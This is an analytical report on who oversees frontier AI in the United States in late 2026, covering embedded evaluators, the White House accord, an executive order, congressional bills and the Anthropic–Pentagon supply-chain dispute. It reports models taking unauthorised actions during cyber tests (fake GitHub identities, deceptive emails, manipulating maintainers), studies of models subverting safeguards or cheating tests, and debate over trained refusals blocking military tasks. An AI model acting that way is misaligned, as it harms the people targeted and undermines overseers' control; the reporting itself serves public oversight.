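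Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started working inside the company, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff have company hardware, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can remove information in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the information.

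These terms are better than what the companies first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. That fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

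Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and most get less than METR, which is in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic currently has some control over what the public learns about one of the gravest risks.

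METR published reviews of other parts of that risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had also reviewed Anthropic's reports before its staff moved in, so the reviews alone don't show how much the new access has helped. It would be a clearer sign if METR reported something that Anthropic had missed or would have preferred to keep quiet.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't switch regulators because it dislikes the examiner's report. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

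### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their assignments are limited:

- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
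- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI has not fulfilled Altman's pledge with these agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The need for such a check was one of the main reasons for wanting outsiders inside the company, given what its employees knew about its agents in May and June.

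Conversations with employees are restricted too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would give an employee with bad news about a manager reason to stay silent. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

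OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Early signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion.

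The agreements make some of these limits visible. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and the access OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This kind of model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the public could learn the least about it.

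### The White House accord's auditors

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It applies to more companies but is less demanding. The accord has four layers. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

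The accord is voluntary, but its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or tell them how to test. The companies will set the standards together, and the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire an auditor who had helped design its controls, or keep the worst risks out of the audit. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but Boeing's experience supports her argument.

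CNA reported that the signatories agreed at their meeting in early December to hire their auditors by the end of the year, so it is too early to say whether they have done so. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a six-week pilot on terms the company sets can count towards an audit, the accord's third layer may be weak.

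| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who learns what it finds | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | The president and Senate | Mostly the companies it regulates, through fees under federal law | The public, with exceptions for security and trade secrets | Yes |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president and Senate | Congress | The energy secretary, who must reply, and the public unless the matter is classified | No |
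| Boeing's authorised employees | Boeing before the crashes; the FAA must now approve them | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA | They can withhold approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | The public, apart from narrow redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; the public for released models, after redactions | No |
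| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | The company's board committee | No |

A regulator can take an industry's money and still refuse it permission, as the NRC can, provided that companies can't withhold the fees or hire someone else. AI evaluators that refuse fees can still lose access to a company's models. It would help if a public body chose the evaluators, or at least had to approve their dismissal. The government's own testing centre would be an awkward choice for this role because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact", according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

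Congress could begin by giving AI evaluators the powers of the weapons safety board, which wouldn't require a new licensing system. Evaluators would have a legal right to information and staff, and companies would have to respond publicly to their recommendations by a deadline. These powers would probably have been enough to make OpenAI explain in June why it was letting its cyber evaluations continue. Forcing OpenAI to stop them would have required a regulator with powers like the NRC's.

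## Assigning the testing and release of frontier models in the United States

No federal body can refuse permission for a frontier model the way the NRC can refuse a licence for a reactor. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary testing scheme led by security officials, and the White House kept the scheme's rules secret. The government had also intervened in particular releases, in one case through export law.

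### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can. The order's third section gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A model above the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can offer it to the government before releasing it.

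| Task under the order | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test and the framework | The treasury secretary, the defence secretary (through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (through the director of CISA) | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST) |
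| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials |
| Choosing "trusted partners" for early access | Developers, together with the government | Nobody named |
| Running a clearinghouse for software flaws | The treasury secretary | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

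The order doesn't mention CAISI, the government's civilian AI tester. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it could influence the design only through NIST's head. Commerce isn't among the departments that the NSA director must consult on the determination.

It is unclear whether the NSA director's power covers setting the threshold, classifying each model, or both, because the sentence that grants it comes straight after one about setting the threshold. Most commentators have assumed it covers both.

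The order is also narrow. Developers choose whether to take part. The test covers only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks wrote that the cut to 30 calendar days was a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a real jump in cyber capability, not to every new version.

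A company that declines to hand over its model can still be given the label. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can assess any AI model and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can neither see the benchmark nor contest it. In practice, the NSA would need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so companies are most likely to receive an unwanted label for models already on sale.

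According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provided no new money. If federal systems hold sensitive details of the most capable models, attackers will have a reason to break into those systems.

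The order's third section ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, but this limit applies only to that section. The order's general provisions preserve the powers other laws give government departments, and within weeks the Commerce Department was using one of those powers.

### How officials handled Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June the government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this effectively took them off the market, and that officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Export controls restrict what companies can supply to foreigners and can apply even to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company with customers and staff from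 many countries may find it simplest to switch off a controlled model for everyone.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president. They included Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence.

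Transformer also cites Politico's list of the officials who took part in the first discussions: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. The list includes nobody from CAISI or the NSA. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and their director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on what happened.

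Officials reversed the decision just as informally. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while the deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

Government officials worked closely with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and delayed the model before approving it for its 9 July release. Later that month, Google said it had also given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These cases look more like the voluntary process in the June order, although officials had not yet finished the framework for it.

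A small group that can take a dangerous product off the market within days has some merit. But the group had no published standard, so an outsider can't check whether it treated the two companies alike. A developer also couldn't tell which official it had to satisfy. The NSA director, who makes the most important decision under the executive order, doesn't appear in Transformer's account of the export controls.

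The episode also made testing less voluntary in practice. A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's product has a strong reason to offer its own model for testing, whatever the order says about licensing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Another confirmed this to CBS News two days later but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of which had not seen the framework before. The companies that attended agreed to it.

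What the public knows of the contents comes from people familiar with the briefing and from news reports. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, sets out the main terms:

- The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either of those conditions.
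- Developers submit a model up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one they will launch.
- A mixture of administration officials runs the review, and no single agency is in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of access. The company's own employees have limited access to it during the review.

The executive order had let developers ask about models still under development. Testing a nearly finished model lets the government see the safeguards that customers will get. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and changes are most expensive at that stage.

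The restriction on employees is the only reported term that affects internal deployment, and it applies only in the last few weeks before launch.

The scheme excludes open-weight models. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers this on the same day that Cairncross called for the world to adopt American open-source AI. The government can't make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek take part, and including only American open models would put them at a disadvantage. Still, an early check matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them after release.

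Smaller and open-source developers disagreed about whether being excluded helped them. Exclusion spares them a review, but customers might prefer models that look government-approved. Companies that the White House didn't brief also had to consider opting in to a scheme whose terms they hadn't seen.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control of AI, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Keeping the test itself secret can reasonably be defended, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to score just under the threshold. But that concern doesn't explain why the White House won't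 say who carries out the review or how it chooses trusted partners.

### The civilian testing centre loses ground

CAISI had gained access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit CAISI's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but the White House had the announcement removed from the centre's website while it finished the executive order.

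In April the White House had already removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order. Hindustan Times named Cairncross as one of the officials. He and Bessent had wanted security to count for more in judging models, and some of their colleagues saw the halt as an attempt to take control of testing.

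OpenAI, on the other side, urged officials to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. The company may simply have found CAISI's testers competent, but companies also had a commercial reason to prefer the civilian centre, because developers could ignore its advice, whereas they can't contest a label the NSA applies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about the halt that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

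CAISI kept testing models privately, but outside researchers could no longer check its methods or compare its findings with the companies' claims. The public had little other independent evidence about unreleased models.

The centre changed its name to CAISSI after the order on terminology in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September, but the change gave it no new powers. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

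In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported critics' fears that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

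Moving CAISI's testers closer to the president could address Transformer's complaint in the summer that nobody in government had to listen to CAISI, because testers who work beside decision-makers are harder to ignore. But an informal reporting line leaves little record of who asked for a result to change. If CAISI still published its assessments, outsiders could compare them with the White House's claims. Otherwise, the move would remove a check without replacing it.

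### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Trump didn't announce any power for the Force to test models or block their release.

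The Force could still settle disputes the executive order left open. Clayton leads the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he could decide who speaks for the government when officials are worried about a model. In October, a developer might have heard from Clayton, Cairncross, Kratsios or the NSA director, each of whom had some claim to be in charge.

Trump has told the Force to ensure that America leads the world in superintelligence. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The group that will advise on the technology's dangers therefore also has the job of promoting it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1974.

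### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British testing centre, the AI Security Institute, has no direct regulatory powers either. It has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer, and more than three times its staff. Transformer includes a loan in the American centre's budget, bringing it to about $15 million this year, so other comparisons show a wider gap. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI might have shared findings privately, so these lists are an imperfect measure of the two centres' work.

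The institute also has better connections inside its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and helps other parts of government with regulation.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. British intelligence agencies therefore got access through civilian testers, whereas the American order puts the NSA in charge and consults the civilian testers' parent department. The British arrangement shows that intelligence agencies can contribute their skills without making the decision, though the institute's own access depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American.

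Even competent testers can cause harm. The institute disclosed that during its cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. A government that authorises an agency to run tests should also name someone who can stop them.

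### Should the NSA both set the standard and apply it?

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, which leaves nobody outside with the access and technical knowledge to catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through unnoticed, because the evidence that it was wrong would be classified too. The order also has no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or bank that doesn't get early access can't find out why.

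The federation would keep the classified process but add an assessor, which the Defense Department would choose from its federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres are independently run, and their contracts restrict work for anyone but the government, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and staff with AI and cybersecurity experience. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud computing services for government use. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

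This would make the assessors more independent of the companies than the auditors in the White House accord are. They would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would select and pay them. The proposal would work better if the assessors also reported to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can see classified evidence.

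Supporters of the order have good reasons for wanting security agencies in the lead. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasises that the government gets an "early look" at powerful models and their security risks. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and which weaknesses they look for. It can compare a model's abilities with secret information that CAISSI couldn't use in a public report. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

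Those are strong arguments for letting the NSA run the cyber tests, but weaker ones for letting it decide alone what counts as dangerous, since that depends partly on how much risk the public should accept. The NSA's expertise also doesn't extend to biology. CAISI's remit included biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, but the order creates no equivalent test for biological weapons.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it might be reluctant to report software flaws that a model finds if it could use them first. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model that a company submits, but the public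 hasn't seen them.

### Rival divisions in Congress

Bills from Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, and Gottheimer would divide authority over AI in very different ways. Trahan thinks AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Gottheimer would give the NSA more power than it has now.

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk describes how it would work:

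1. The Commerce Department writes the rules, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial change, its developer gives the NSA access to it, with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for serious cyber dangers and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 if necessary.
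4. The developer can generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. It can also deploy if the government doesn't finish the review in time.

This would separate the rule-writer from the tester, which is most of what the Federation of American Scientists wanted. It would also cover more hazards than the executive order. But the NSA would need to borrow specialists to judge chemical and biological risks, and the bill places the check at deployment, which is too late for a model that escapes during training or evaluation.

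The NSA can prevent a release during the first 60 days, but after that the release goes ahead unless the agency has acted. American drug law has a similar rule for clinical trials, which a company can start 30 days after applying if the regulator hasn't objected. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay and gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers. But if Congress didn't fund those reviewers, models could reach the public before anyone had finished reviewing them, and the busiest periods would be the most dangerous. A safer version would let the NSA extend the deadline for a model that had already failed an important test, with a court or a senior official reviewing the extension.

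The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

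The Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft by the same two members, would divide authority differently. The government would license private organisations to audit frontier companies. Each company would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would leave NIST, stay within Commerce, and oversee the auditors. Boeing's history suggests that licensing auditors would help only if the companies couldn't pressure them.

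The AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, is more modest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. The bill would make it much harder for a president to abolish the centre or redirect its work, though companies could still ignore the centre's advice.

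The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists to promote economic growth and might resist a finding that a profitable model was unsafe. The Energy Department has scientists with security clearances and experience handling nuclear secrets. But it also has computing agreements with AI companies and runs the Genesis Mission, so it too would have an interest in promoting AI.

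Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause on development. Under the other bills, development continues while officials look for dangerous models, whereas a pause would stop it until somebody justifies restarting. That would avoid relying on tests that a model might recognise and cheat. It would also make the decision to restart the most important one. If ending a pause takes another act of Congress, legislators would have to judge the technical evidence themselves. If an agency can end it, Congress would need to settle the same questions about expertise and independence as in a licensing scheme.

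| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | A mixture of officials | Nobody, under the order itself | In force |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with defence and intelligence officials | The NSA | The NSA, until its deadline passes | Before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
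| FRONTIER Act | A civilian-led federal framework | Auditors, at least for AI that builds its successors | Unsettled | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No binding rules | CAISSI, under a new name | Nobody | Approved in committee, but not law |

Congress hasn't passed the Sanders-Casar bill either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and all unpassed bills lapse with it. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees would have to start over, even on the bill that the Science Committee approved unanimously.

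Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in November, which Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will control the committees and be able to demand documents, perhaps including the secret framework. But they will lack the two-thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto and the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. A mandatory scheme would therefore need some Republican support, and probably Trump's signature.

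### The legal authority for a mandatory scheme

A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but needs a statute to make a private company seek permission before releasing a product. Existing laws provide only parts of a licensing system. Export law was enough to act against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it covers transfers to foreigners and is poorly suited to dangers that are mainly domestic. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report large training runs and safety tests, but forbidding a release would be much harder to justify under that Act.

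If the government tried to combine these laws into a licensing scheme, the courts might well reject it, since the Supreme Court has said that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A new statute would have to specify which models it covers, which body reviews them, what companies must hand over, and what happens to those that refuse. If the NSA reviewed the models, the statute should explicitly define its powers over American companies, because the agency's existing work is foreign intelligence and the protection of national security systems.

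Congress would have to change the present system before making it compulsory. At least part of the definition of a covered model would have to be public, because the government can't fairly punish a company for breaking a law unless the company can know which models the law covers. Companies would also need a way to appeal. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order that made it sell its American wind farms on national security grounds. An AI developer would probably claim the same right, and the NSA would then have to explain some of its reasons.

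Rules for open-weight models would also raise a First Amendment question. In 2000, in a case about publishing encryption software, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court has settled whether the same protection covers model weights, which people can't read the way they read code. If it does, the government would need stronger reasons to stop a developer from publishing weights than to stop it from selling access to a model running on its own computers.

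## Deciding who limits military use after the handover

The testing schemes and bills in Washington mostly concern the weeks before a developer releases a model. When the armed forces are the customer, someone must also decide how they may use the model after the handover. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, failed to agree on who should decide. They were still in court in late November.

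### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

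That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

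On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that he could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

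On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

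### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. One law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the case over that law on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

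Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't access the model, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

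The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive. It didn't matter that Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

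Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

Katsas was right that training can limit a customer as firmly as a remote switch, and a new contract can't remove a refusal the model has already learned. But other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so his reasoning could apply to almost any of them. The majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused tasks for government users. Lin described one from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency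 to fix the problem. The Pentagon can look for unwanted refusals when it tests a model, and Lin noted that it hadn't explained in its records why those tests would be insufficient.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear this case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the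 executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Yet the government had not cut all ties with Anthropic. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the company's Mythos model in April, according to news reports in the court record.

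### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Neither court had to decide whether a company should limit how the armed forces use its model. The Pentagon objects to such limits mainly on democratic grounds, arguing that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces and Congress can question his defence secretary, but neither can remove Amodei.

Another argument is practical and resembles General Dees's worry about renting AI that the military can't control. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to allow exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. An officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. In another incident, an Anthropic executive speaking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company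 had no objection, but an officer planning the next operation might still wonder whether the company would object.

The Pentagon has been inconsistent about what it would lose. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two uses in the court record. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

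However, the maker of a product often knows best where it fails. An aircraft manufacturer that tells an air force how much weight a plane can carry is not vetoing its strategy. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is partly about reliability, so tests could help settle it. If the Pentagon showed that a model identified targets reliably under realistic conditions, the company would have less reason to refuse.

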